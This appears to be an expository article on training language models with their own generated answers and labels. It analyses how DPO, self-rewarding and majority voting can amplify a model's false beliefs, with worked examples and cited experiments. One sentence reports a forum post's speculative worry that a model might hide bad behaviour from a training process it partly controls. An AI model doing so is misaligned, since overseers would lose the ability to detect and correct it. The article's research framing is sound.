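# Self-generated training data for language models and the amplification of their own errors

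## How a language model writes and labels its own training data

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers usually build one in two stages. Pretraining on web pages, books and code gives the model its general knowledge, and post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training needs examples of good answers. At first, people wrote these examples and ranked the model's attempts, but language models now do much of this work. They write the answers and often label one of two answers as better.

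Self-generated training data is text written by a model that developers then use to train the same model or its next version. It differs from distillation, in which a stronger model supplies the answers for a weaker one and may correct the weaker one's mistakes. A model trained on its own answers has no stronger model to correct it, so if it has learned something false and nobody checks its answers, the mistake can enter the data as a correct answer.

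### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model to reproduce given answers. Each example pairs a prompt with one answer, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that answer, word by word. To build InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used SFT data covering about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

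A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so developers can collect more comparisons than written answers. Ouyang and colleagues gathered human rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The labels don't have to come from people, and the training that follows works the same way regardless of who or what produced them.

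In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a reward function gives it a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, so the model needs no example answer to copy. For InstructGPT, the score came from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. For tasks with known solutions, the score can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the departure, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

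Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to the penalised problem: the best model gives each answer its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives β times the logarithm of a probability ratio, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when one compares two answers, which leaves a loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) for each pair:

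loss = −log σ( β · log( p(chosen) / q(chosen) ) − β · log( p(rejected) / q(rejected) ) )

Here p is an answer's probability under the model in training, and q is its probability under the reference model. The first ratio measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The logistic function σ converts the difference between the logarithms of these ratios, multiplied by β, into a number between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that number is close to 1. At the start p equals q, so both logarithms are zero, σ gives one half and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. Training has the strongest effect on pairs that the model still ranks in the opposite order to the label.

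No term in this formula measures truth. At the start of training, swapping the two labels would reverse the direction of the pair's update to the model without changing its size.

### One question, three kinds of label

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia 32 times, and it answers Sydney 20 times and Canberra, the right answer, 12 times. The example is invented, and today's models would get it right, but the same steps apply to obscure facts, where a reader would not notice the error.

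A constructed label depends on how the two answers were produced, and nobody checks either answer. In *GRATH*, a method meant to make models more truthful, Chen, Song and Li (2024) gave the model a question and asked it to "generate a correct answer and an incorrect answer", both plausible. The answer it offered as correct became the chosen answer. These are closed-book answers, which a model gives from memory; for an open-book answer, it has a relevant document in its prompt. Asked for the capital of Australia, the model will probably offer Sydney as correct, and could offer Canberra as the plausible mistake. The error enters when the model writes this pair, and DPO then raises the probability of Sydney relative to Canberra.

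The argument for this design is that the chosen answer only has to be truer than the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes more generally that a model can improve from a pair of weak answers, even when SFT on the chosen one would hurt it, as long as the chosen one is better in some informative way. The results were consistent with this hypothesis in controlled tests that varied features such as the number of bold sections in an answer. However, a short factual answer often leaves little room for one wrong answer to be better than another. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, a pair that prefers Sydney to Canberra is in the wrong order. A pair that prefers Sydney to Melbourne gives no information about the capital, but training on it still shifts probability towards Sydney.

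Another way to construct labels is to mark a larger model's answer as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared such labels with known answers on search and reasoning tasks. Only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs contained one right and one wrong answer. Among these, the label was correct in 84.5% to 89.1% of search pairs but only about two thirds of reasoning pairs. In most of the remaining pairs both answers were wrong, so the accuracy figures overstate how much of the training data had a meaningful order.

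A self-judged label comes from a model that scores or compares its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write four answers to each prompt and score each one out of five. They averaged three rounds of scoring, labelled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected, and discarded pairs with tied scores. The scoring prompt covered relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but had no separate point for accuracy. It also mentioned web search, but the model had no search tool.

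The false belief can affect both the writing and the judging of answers. With the odds above, all four answers name Sydney about 15% of the time, leaving even a perfect judge no right answer to pick. When the answers differ, the model scores them using the same memory that produced them, and a full, fluent paragraph about Sydney may score higher than a terse "Canberra". Judging helps when a model recognises a right answer more reliably than it writes one, which is least likely when the same false belief affects both.

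A pseudo-label is a model's own answer, often its most frequent one, used in place of a known correct answer. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) sampled 32 chains of reasoning for each question, took a majority vote over the final answers and kept every chain that reached the most common answer. They then trained the model on those chains with SFT. One example is a restaurant bill with a $10 appetiser, four main courses at $20 each and a 20% tip. Two of the three printed chains reach $108. The third leaves out the appetiser and reaches $96, so the majority vote excludes it.

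Slips of that sort tend to produce different wrong answers on separate attempts. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the winning answer is "not necessarily a correct answer", but on school mathematics they found that answers with more votes were more often right. A false belief, however, leads many attempts to the same wrong answer. Sydney wins by 20 votes to 12, so all 20 chains that name it go into the training set and the 12 correct ones are left out. This is a systematic label error, a labelling mistake that recurs for the same kind of content and so does not average out. Drawing more samples would only make it more certain that Sydney wins.

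Later methods turned the vote into other training signals. *Semantic Voting* (2025) lists one that pairs the most popular answer with the least popular for DPO, and notes that exact voting works only where a program can match answers, as in arithmetic or multiple choice. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the vote as a reward. The current model answers each question several times, and every answer that agrees with the majority gets a reward of 1. The vote is then repeated with the updated model, so a belief that won in one round influences the majority answer in the next.

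### Why developers train on a model's own answers

The most obvious reason to use a language model for labeling is cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost 6 cents from a language model and 67 cents from a human annotator, before the cost of training annotators or hiring experts. The gap has since widened. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with updates to November 2026) puts a human label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a model's label at under one cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have the reverse. Noise averages out as a dataset grows but bias does not, so a model's labels can be very consistent and still repeat the same error.

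There are also few people who can judge the answers to hard tasks. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) pointed out that AI systems already matched or exceeded people on some tasks, and wanted supervision methods that could keep up. They required the supervising model to grow in ability along with the model it supervises and to stay aligned with human intentions. Yuan and colleagues argued that superhuman systems would need "superhuman feedback", which human raters could not supply.

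The least obvious motive is that a model's own text may be better training data for it than a person's. An expert's answer may contain facts that the model never learned. SFT on that answer may not teach the model those facts properly, but it does teach the model to make claims it has no basis for. *FLAME* (2024) therefore kept human answers for prompts that need no facts and used the pretrained model's own answers for those that do. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) identifies two gaps in this reasoning. The model's own answer can be wrong because the model made something up or because it repeated a falsehood it had learned.

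Experiments by Becker and colleagues support both the motive and the objection: staying within a model's knowledge seems to reduce invention, but letting the model write freely is a poor way to keep it there. They trained a small model, Qwen 3 4B, on several versions of the same 3,468 examples and checked the biographies it then wrote against Wikipedia. Evidence supported 36.0% of its claims after training on human-written answers and 34.0% after training on self-written answers in the manner of *FLAME*, so the switch alone did not help. Removing claims that outside evidence failed to support raised the figure to 42.3%. The best method kept the human answers but cut every claim that the model could not recall consistently when questioned. It reached 56.2%, partly because the model now declined to answer about half of the 500 biography requests. A separate test varied only the share of facts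 in the training answers that the model already knew. Evidence supported 39.1% of its claims when it knew none of those facts, 39.5% when it knew half and 51.8% when it knew them all.

Self-generated text also protects skills that new training would otherwise erase. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning and attributed reinforcement learning's smaller losses to its use of answers from the current model. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data helped substantially, but using only answers from the starting model was not enough. Their reward checked for correct answers, so the result does not show that unchecked data would have the same effect. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that text from the model could replace the original pretraining data as a way to limit forgetting, which is useful to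 people who have a model but not that data.

### Early history and a warning

Training a system on its own guesses, known as pseudo-labels, is older than language models, and image classifiers were trained this way for years. Two papers introduced the practice to language-model training in late 2022. In October, Huang and colleagues reported that majority-vote training raised a 540-billion-parameter Google model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 74.4% to 82.1% without using any known answers.

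In December, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to be harmless. They gave a model prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, criticised its answer against a written principle, and rewrote it, often several times. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on the final versions. In the next phase, a model judged which of two answers better fit a principle. They trained a preference model on these choices and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. About ten principles replaced the human labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues conceded that the approach meant further automating, "and quite possibly obscuring", decisions.

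Earlier reward models stayed fixed during training. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues used self-rewarding models, which both write answers and score them. Each version scored the answers that would train the next, in the hope that judging would improve along with writing. Feedback from models has since become a default method in post-training, according to Lambert. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes how the company's model, Claude, writes training conversations and ranks possible responses, all of which can be used to train future versions.

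As early as January 2023, a forum post titled *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* argued that fine-tuning a model on its own outputs could amplify its failures of both ability and alignment. It used Constitutional AI and the work of Huang and colleagues as examples, but acknowledged that experiments so far had "found more benefit than harm". It also cited older research on learning with few labels, including a 2020 study by Arazo and colleagues of confirmation bias in image classifiers that learn from their own pseudo-labels. Its most speculative concern was that a model might hide bad behaviour from a training process it partly controls. It recommended letting models point out flaws but leaving the final judgement to people. The post included no experiment of its own, and "amplify" can refer to several different results.

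### Four different outcomes

An error persists if the new model makes it as often as the old one did. The model answered "Sydney" in 20 of 32 attempts before training and still does so at the same rate afterwards. This is a disadvantage if checked data would have corrected the mistake, but the training has not made it more frequent.

An error spreads if it appears in contexts that the training data did not cover. For example, a model trained only on the wrong answer that Sydney is Australia's capital might also place the Australian parliament there, or plan a diplomat's trip to the city. Training on model-written text can affect behaviour beyond the text's own subject. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that model-written documents in line with its constitution contributed to less misbehaviour in test scenarios unlike the training material. The mechanism is not obviously limited to desirable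 changes like this one, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular factual error spreads in the same way.

In the strict sense, amplification means that an error or trait becomes stronger or more frequent than it was in the model that generated the data. Majority voting could cause this. The old model names Sydney in 62.5% of its attempts, but after the vote every training answer to that question names Sydney. A model that learned those answers perfectly would say Sydney every time. Such training is a form of sharpening, which moves probability towards answers the model already favours. It would equally reinforce Canberra if that answer had won the vote, so average accuracy can rise while particular errors become more frequent. The gain on GSM8K is an average, so it does not rule out such an increase in particular errors.

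Degradation affects the whole model, which may lose fluency, variety or unrelated skills. When Chen, Song and Li ran many rounds of *GRATH*, one of their accuracy measures sometimes could not be computed, and they suspected that the model had drifted too far to produce fluent text. Model collapse, the loss of rare content and then of quality over successive generations of training on model output, is also a form of degradation. Degradation need not strengthen a model's existing false beliefs, but the two can occur together. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted traits in models and retrained them on their own output. In the rare cases where SFT strengthened a trait, the text generally became less coherent as well.

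## What the mathematics says about errors in self-made labels

### Random and systematic errors

If 10% of the labels in a set of preference pairs are wrong, a model trained on it may learn nearly the same thing as it would from a clean set, or it may learn one falsehood very firmly. The DPO loss alone is enough to show that the outcome depends on how the wrong labels are distributed across the pairs.

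Take many pairs that contrast a true answer with a false one, and let e be the fraction with the wrong label. Let g be the reward gap, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, counted as positive when training has moved the odds towards the true answer. A correct label contributes −log σ(g) to the loss and a wrong one contributes −log σ(−g), so the average is

average loss = −(1 − e) · log σ(g) − e · log σ(−g)

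The slope of this average is σ(g) − (1 − e). It reaches zero, and training comes to rest, when

g = log( (1 − e) / e )

The gap g settles at about 2.2 when 10% of labels are wrong, at 0.85 when 30% are wrong and at zero when 50% are wrong. More wrong labels make the gap smaller, but its direction stays right as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If no labels are wrong, g never settles and keeps growing until developers stop the training. The same happens if all the labels are wrong, but g grows in the wrong direction.

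Now suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and the labels are wrong on all 100 pairs that concern one fact the model has learned wrongly and right on the other 900. The overall error rate is still 10%, but for that fact e equals 1, and training pushes towards the falsehood without limit. If only 90 of the 100 labels were wrong, the gap would settle at −2.2, as large in favour of the falsehood as it was in favour of the truth under 10% random noise. "90% of labels are correct" therefore describes both this harmful dataset and the harmless one with random errors.

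Most of the mathematics on wrong preference labels concerns random flips. *Provably Robust DPO* gives a bound for a version of DPO that corrects for them. The trained model falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) times √(d/n), where e is the probability that a label is flipped, d is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of pairs. Matching the bound for labels with no flips therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. The proof assumes a simple form of model and a starting model that already covers the relevant kinds of answer.

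| Labels flipped at random | Reward gap under ordinary DPO | Pairs needed for the same bound, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 1 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 6.3 |
| 45% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Ordinary DPO can still work well under this kind of noise. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports a test that compared a model's answers on a set of planning tasks with those of PaLM 2-L, a large Google model. After SFT alone, the model won 47.7% of comparisons. DPO raised this to 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped, 81.5% with 20% and 79.6% with 30%. The drop may differ in size on other tasks, but the formula predicts a slow decline.

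Random labeling errors average out only if several pairs concern the same point. Self-rewarding methods often make a single pair per prompt. If only one pair covers an obscure fact, a random flip of its label trains the model toward the wrong answer, just as a misconception would.

Developers who know the rate of random flips can subtract their effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

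corrected loss = [ (1 − e) · loss(label as given) − e · loss(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. According to the guide, most real annotation noise is between 5% and 20%. The correction slightly worsens the effect of systematic errors. If developers assume 10% random noise, the gradient of the corrected loss at the start of training is 1.25 times that of the ordinary loss on every pair, including the pairs that teach the misconception.

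Other work models less uniform labelling errors. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), labels are more likely to flip when the options are close in strength, as they might for a hesitant human annotator. Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the chance of a flip depend on the pair. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse mislabelling and uncertainty over a limited number of training steps. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* covers asymmetric noise, which can come from annotators' biases, and argues that developers can treat it as symmetric.

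Errors caused by hesitation are fairly mild, because they occur where the two answers are almost equally good. When the model has a misconception, it makes errors where it is sure, and no loss function can correct these without information from outside the labels. If 90% of the labels on a question favour Sydney, the data look the same whether Sydney is right or the model falsely believes it is.

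The same formula shows that training on constructed labels can amplify an error even when the labels only copy the model's own odds. In the earlier example, the model names Sydney 62.5% of the time and Canberra 37.5%. Suppose it writes this pair many times and offers Sydney as the correct answer at the same 62.5% rate. Then e is 0.625 and the gap is −0.51. If training runs to its resting point, the probability of Sydney rises to 73.5% with β at 1, and to 99.6% with β at 0.1, a common setting.

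### Majority voting on one question

Majority voting goes further than copying the odds, because it gives all the credit to one answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what follows when the vote serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind used for tasks whose answers a program can check.)

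Their derivation starts from the solution that also underlies DPO: the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With rewards of 1 and 0, the majority answer's probability gets multiplied by e^(1/β) and every other answer's by 1. If p is the probability of the majority answer, one full update gives

new p = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

Each full update multiplies the odds on the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β = 1 and a wrong answer starts with probability 0.60, its odds are 1.5, and three updates raise them to 4.1, 11.1 and 30.1. Its probability rises to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. If the right answer had the remaining 0.40, its probability falls to 0.20, 0.08 and 0.03. If the majority answer were right, the same updates would raise its probability by the same amounts, and the training would succeed.

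In real training, each update is a small step towards the current optimum, and a new vote follows. He and colleagues prove that this process converges under two assumptions. The first is that the majority is stable, meaning that the same answer wins every vote. The second is that learning is effective, meaning that every update raises that answer's probability. The proof uses a slightly stronger version of the second assumption, in which each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum, because steps that shrank too fast could leave the probability short of 1.

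Under these assumptions, p converges to 1. The final model always gives the answer that won the first vote, and the chains of reasoning that lead to it keep their original proportions. The total probability of all other answers, 1 − p, shrinks geometrically. With full updates, each round eventually multiplies it by e^(−1/β), or about 0.37 for β = 1. With partial updates, it shrinks more slowly.

The climb to certainty also depends on which model serves as the reference. The derivation measures each round's departure from the newest model, so each round builds on the last one's gain. If developers kept the original model as the reference throughout, and the majority never changed, the optimum in the example would stay at 0.80 however long training ran. This protection is weak at typical settings. With β at 0.1, the optimum for the same wrong answer is 0.99997.

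He and colleagues checked their assumptions by training on four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 sampled answers in each vote. The leading answers began with between 6.6% and 15.1% of the samples, so they were the most frequent answers but not true majorities. After 50 steps they had between 98.5% and 99.8%, and the leading answer to each problem never changed. But with so many votes, a less likely answer has little chance of winning. With the 8 votes used in most of their other runs, and a 60–40 split between two answers, the less likely answer would win about 29% of the time if a coin toss settled ties.

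They also sketch an argument that extends the result to other rewards that rise with the model's confidence, such as the probability of the answer. They conclude that training helps where the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness and reinforces errors where it does not.

### Many questions trained together

In their training runs, He and colleagues found that voting was stable with up to 128 problems and broke down with 512 or more. A theorem about one question does not account for this, because if each question only settled on its first majority answer, the number of other questions should not matter. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the parameters that questions share.

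Ding begins with a single question that has two possible answers, + and −, and a vote among three samples. Let p be the probability of +. Training adjusts the logarithm of the odds on +. A rewarded + raises it in proportion to 1 − p, and a rewarded − lowers it in proportion to p. A sampled + earns its reward unless both other samples are −, so with probability 1 − (1 − p)². A sampled − earns one with probability 1 − p². Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the average push, or drift:

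drift = p(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − p)²] − p(1 − p) · [1 − p²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The drift is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below. On average, the model therefore becomes more likely to give the answer it already gives most often, even though individual votes sometimes go the other way. The upward drift is largest at p = 0.79 and shrinks as the model approaches certainty.

With several questions, some changes to a network's parameters move all its answers the same way, for instance by favouring short answers or one particular number. Ding calls this a shared direction and writes the log-odds for question i as u_i + λv, where u_i is specific to that question, v is common to all of them and λ sets how strongly v affects each one.

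Suppose half the questions lean towards + and half towards −, all with 60% confidence. Their drifts have equal size (0.048) and opposite signs, so v stays where it is. If v then moves slightly towards + by chance, the questions leaning towards + rise to 62% confidence and their drift grows to 0.057, while those leaning towards − fall to 58% and their drift shrinks to 0.039. The drifts no longer cancel, and the difference pushes v further towards +. This feedback requires drift to grow with confidence, which it does while p is between 0.21 and 0.79. Outside that range, a push shared by all the questions fades.

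Two processes therefore compete. Training makes each question more confident and so carries it out of the unstable range, but with N questions each one gets only 1/N of the training signal. The shared direction collects the signal from all of them. Adding questions prolongs the unstable period without slowing the growth of v, and above a critical number the shared direction wins:

N_c ≈ log(1/δ) / ( λ² · log(F_max / F_start) )

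Here δ is the size of the chance imbalance that starts the process, F_start is the drift at the initial level of confidence and F_max is the drift's peak value of 0.096. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62%, close to the model's confidence in Sydney, the threshold was about 536 questions. Ding set the initial majority to be right on 80% of them. Above the threshold, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every question ended up with the same answer. The threshold was 189 questions at an initial confidence of 54% and 8,740 at 75%. Populations in which every question started above 79% confidence never collapsed.

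This harm differs from the one in He and colleagues' theorem. Below the threshold, training reinforces the initial majority answer to each question, whether it is right or wrong. Above it, even a correct majority answer can change, so the assumption of a stable majority fails for a large part of the dataset. High initial confidence prevents this change, but it preserves wrong answers as well as right ones.

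Shared parameters can also help. If becoming surer about one question makes the model surer of its current answers to the others, all the questions leave the unstable range sooner. In the theory, if this effect is strong enough, no collapse occurs, however many questions there are.

Ding tested the explanation on a small Transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. It received six digits and had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. After training briefly on correct labels, it continued training on the majority votes of its own answers. One version processed the digits twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other. This cancelled anything that shifted all outputs equally, which removed the shared direction. This version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back in, collapse returned,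 and with a strong enough bias nearly every run failed. The plain network collapsed more often when it had more training questions or started out less confident.

This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the collapse, since adding or removing it changed the outcome on the same task. The theory's numerical predictions were much less successful. Ding measured each network before self-training and predicted whether it would collapse. The best method was right in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time, although it ranked risky set-ups above safe ones. Most of its errors were collapses it had not predicted. In one set-up, where the theory predicted no growth in the shared direction, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Part of the reason is that the theory treats the links between questions as fixed, although they change as a network learns.

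As a possible remedy, Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across questions. The bonus preserved accuracy in the simulations. In the Transformer, it stopped the network from giving every question the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned another rule unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it is still unclear whether this mechanism explains the threshold between 128 and 512 problems.

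### When sharpening brings out better answers

Making a model more likely to give the answers it scores highest improves it if those answers are better than the ones it usually gives. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, studied when training can achieve this. They accept that a model cannot create information by training on its own output, but argue that it may contain knowledge that ordinary sampling seldom brings out.

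A model that picks the most likely word or piece of a word at every step does not always produce the most likely complete answer. Finding that answer can be computationally intractable, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. The model can therefore score its own answers by their probability and train on the highest-scoring ones, so that it doesn't have to search each time someone asks a question.

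Huang, Block and colleagues define the reward as the logarithm of the whole answer's probability under the starting model. They call a model sharpened if it gives the starting model's most likely answer with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a small fraction ε of prompts. In the SFT version of the method, the model writes N answers to each prompt and trains on the most likely one.

The number of samples needed depends on coverage, which they measure by averaging 1/(probability of the most likely answer) over prompts. A prompt contributes 1.7 to the average if that probability is 0.60, and 1,000 if it is one in a thousand. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample answers and read their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this average. The SFT version comes close to this minimum, but it also needs a network flexible enough to represent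 the selected answers.

The reinforcement-learning version has an exact solution, which raises each answer's starting probability to the power 1 + 1/β and then rescales. For β = 1 this squares the odds, the same step that took Sydney from 62.5% to 73.5% under constructed labels. The guarantee here also requires the most likely answer's probability to exceed the runner-up's by a fixed ratio, and the number of samples needed grows as this margin narrows. A variant that explores unusual answers can avoid the dependence on coverage, at least for some classes of model.

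In these theorems, "improvement" means putting more probability on the starting model's most likely text, whether or not that text is correct. Huang, Block and colleagues separately tested the hypothesis that this text is also more accurate, using mathematics, logic, science questions and a number game. In every combination of model and task they examined, right answers tended to have higher probability than wrong ones. In four of the most promising cases, they then trained the model on its own most likely answers. Compared with the starting model choosing the most likely piece of text at each step, accuracy rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-mini on a set of competition problems and by 12% on a logic test, but by only 2% on GSM8K school mathematics. In the fourth case, Mistral-7B on the competition problems, it rose by 9%, with a wide margin of error. These figures come from the best point in each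 training run and the best of several settings, and choosing those required knowing the right answers.

Choosing from more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was poor at the task and its probabilities were a bad guide to which answers were correct, or because short answers have higher probability and leave out useful reasoning.

The most probable text can also differ from the most common answer. Suppose the 12 samples naming Canberra all consist of that single word, while the 20 naming Sydney are all different paragraphs. The vote selects Sydney, but the most probable complete answer may well be "Canberra". Sharpening by probability would then correct the mistake that voting would reinforce. If the majority instead gave the right answer in varied paragraphs and the minority all gave the same one-word wrong answer, sharpening could replace the right answer with the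 wrong one. The benefit therefore depends on phrasing as much as on knowledge.

*Mind the Gap* describes the general condition for success as a gap between a model's ability to generate answers and its ability to verify them. Such a gap is plausible on many mathematics problems, because checking a solution is easier than finding one. There may be no such gap when the model holds a false belief like the one about Sydney.

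### Guarantees for repeated self-rewarding

Huang, Block and colleagues analysed a single round of training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to many rounds, in which each new model rewards the answers used to train the next. The title refers to the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues, but the proof replaces the model's written judgements with a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to its own answer.

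Their central quantity, κ, is the same coverage average, recomputed for each round's model. They first prove that a single round can fail, meaning that the new model gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less. In the worst case, the share of prompts where this happens grows with √(κ₀/n), where κ₀ is the starting model's κ and n is the number of training examples. One round may therefore not be enough to make a model confident if it starts with its probability spread very thinly.

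For T rounds they bound the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own likeliest answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

( 1 / (γδ√n) ) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability that any round's model gives to its most likely answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest margin between that answer and the runner-up. The proof assumes that both stay above zero in every round and that the network can represent each round's ideal solution. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

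The formula supports less than that. Since c covers every round, including the starting model, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The term that fades is therefore never larger than the one that remains, which still depends on the starting model's least confident prompt. The remaining term can be enormous for long answers. If the likeliest answer has 100 pieces and each has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.000027. With γδ equal to 1, n would then have to exceed roughly 38,000 before the bound dropped below 100% and became informative.

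In this analysis, a poor starting model is one that is unsure, whether or not it is mistaken. When voting raised the wrong answer from 0.60 to 0.97 in the earlier example, that question's contribution to κ fell from 1.67 to 1.03. This counts as progress, even though the right answer has almost disappeared. A model that answered every prompt with the same false sentence, with complete certainty, would have the best possible κ of 1. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but they still describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem gives no such protection, because a model can satisfy it by becoming surer of a bias. The theorem also doesn't cover the separate problem of model collapse.

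### What the proofs leave out

The assumption of a stable majority is reasonable when one answer is a clear favourite and there are many votes, but it is doubtful for close questions. When two answers start near 50%, the average drift is almost zero, and a run of lucky votes can put the minority answer ahead, after which the drift favours it. This will correct some errors and lose some right answers. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using its own confidence as the reward. Its preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, its preference only became more settled. None of the theorems gives the odds of such reversals, although they determine what happens to the errors that would be easiest to fix.

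These proofs also model answers very simply, as labels or strings with probabilities and no logical connections to one another. Ding's shared direction moves all answers the same way, which might represent a habit of style. It does not represent the link between believing that Sydney is Australia's capital and placing the parliament there, so we can learn little from the mathematics about whether a false belief spreads to related facts.

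Open-ended answers are the largest omission from this mathematics. Exact voting cannot handle them, since two biographies of the same person will almost never match. The analysis by He and colleagues explicitly excludes general self-rewarding methods, in which a model scores free text. Huang, Block and colleagues and Fu and colleagues can treat a long answer as one string, but its probability then depends heavily on length and wording. Both groups' theorems would apply to written judgements like those Yuan and colleagues used only if the judgements closely follow that probability, which they may or may not do.

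Long answers also mix true and false statements, but all these analyses assign a single reward to the whole answer. If a biography with nineteen true sentences and one that invents an award receives a higher reward than the alternatives, training raises the probability of the false sentence as well as the true ones.

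## Experiments that assume one of the model's answers is true

Several groups have trained models on labels constructed by assuming that one of the model's answers is true, or at least truer than another. They made this assumption because, for example, they had asked the model for a correct answer or given it a document to read. Such training can make a model more accurate, most clearly when the document supplies facts the model lacked.

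### Asking for a right answer and a wrong one

*GRATH* relies on the model alone for its answers. Chen and colleagues took questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but did not use its official answers. Before each question, they showed the model six worked examples, each pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. One example gave life expectancy in the United States as 78 years in the correct answer and 125 in the incorrect one. Another asked for the square root of a banana, with "I have no comment" as the correct answer and 42 as the incorrect one. The model then had to write its own pair in the same format.

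After dropping replies in the wrong format, the researchers had 1,092 pairs from Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. They ran DPO for 1,000 steps, which took about an hour on one graphics card. The trained model then wrote new "correct" answers to the same questions. These replaced the old chosen answers, and the rejected answers stayed the same. The researchers then ran another 1,000 steps, with the once-trained model as the new reference, to produce the final model.

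Chen and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In the part called MC1, each question has several possible answers, only one of them true, and a model scores a point if it gives the true one the highest probability. The score rose from 30.23% to 54.71%, while the best 70-billion-parameter model in the comparison reached 40.27%. The method also raised the score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat from 28.03% to 44.68%, and that of another small model, Zephyr, from 42.23% to 53.86%. But Zephyr's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 60.70% to 51.39%, a much larger loss than the "slight trade-off" they describe.

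Nobody checked the chosen answers before training. Chen and colleagues later compared some of them with the correct answers and printed a few examples. They gave no overall error rate, though they could have calculated one from ARC's official answers. In one example, a river current pushes a boat north, the wind fills its sails, and the boat travels northeast. When asked which way the wind is pushing, the model gave north as the correct answer and south as the incorrect one. Both are wrong, because the wind must supply the eastward part of the motion. In the second round the model still chose north. On a question about which activity wastes water, it first chose "Brushing teeth" and then, after training, "Taking long showers", which is right. So another round can correct an error or keep it, and without the error rate we can't tell which happened more often.

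### What the TruthfulQA gain measures

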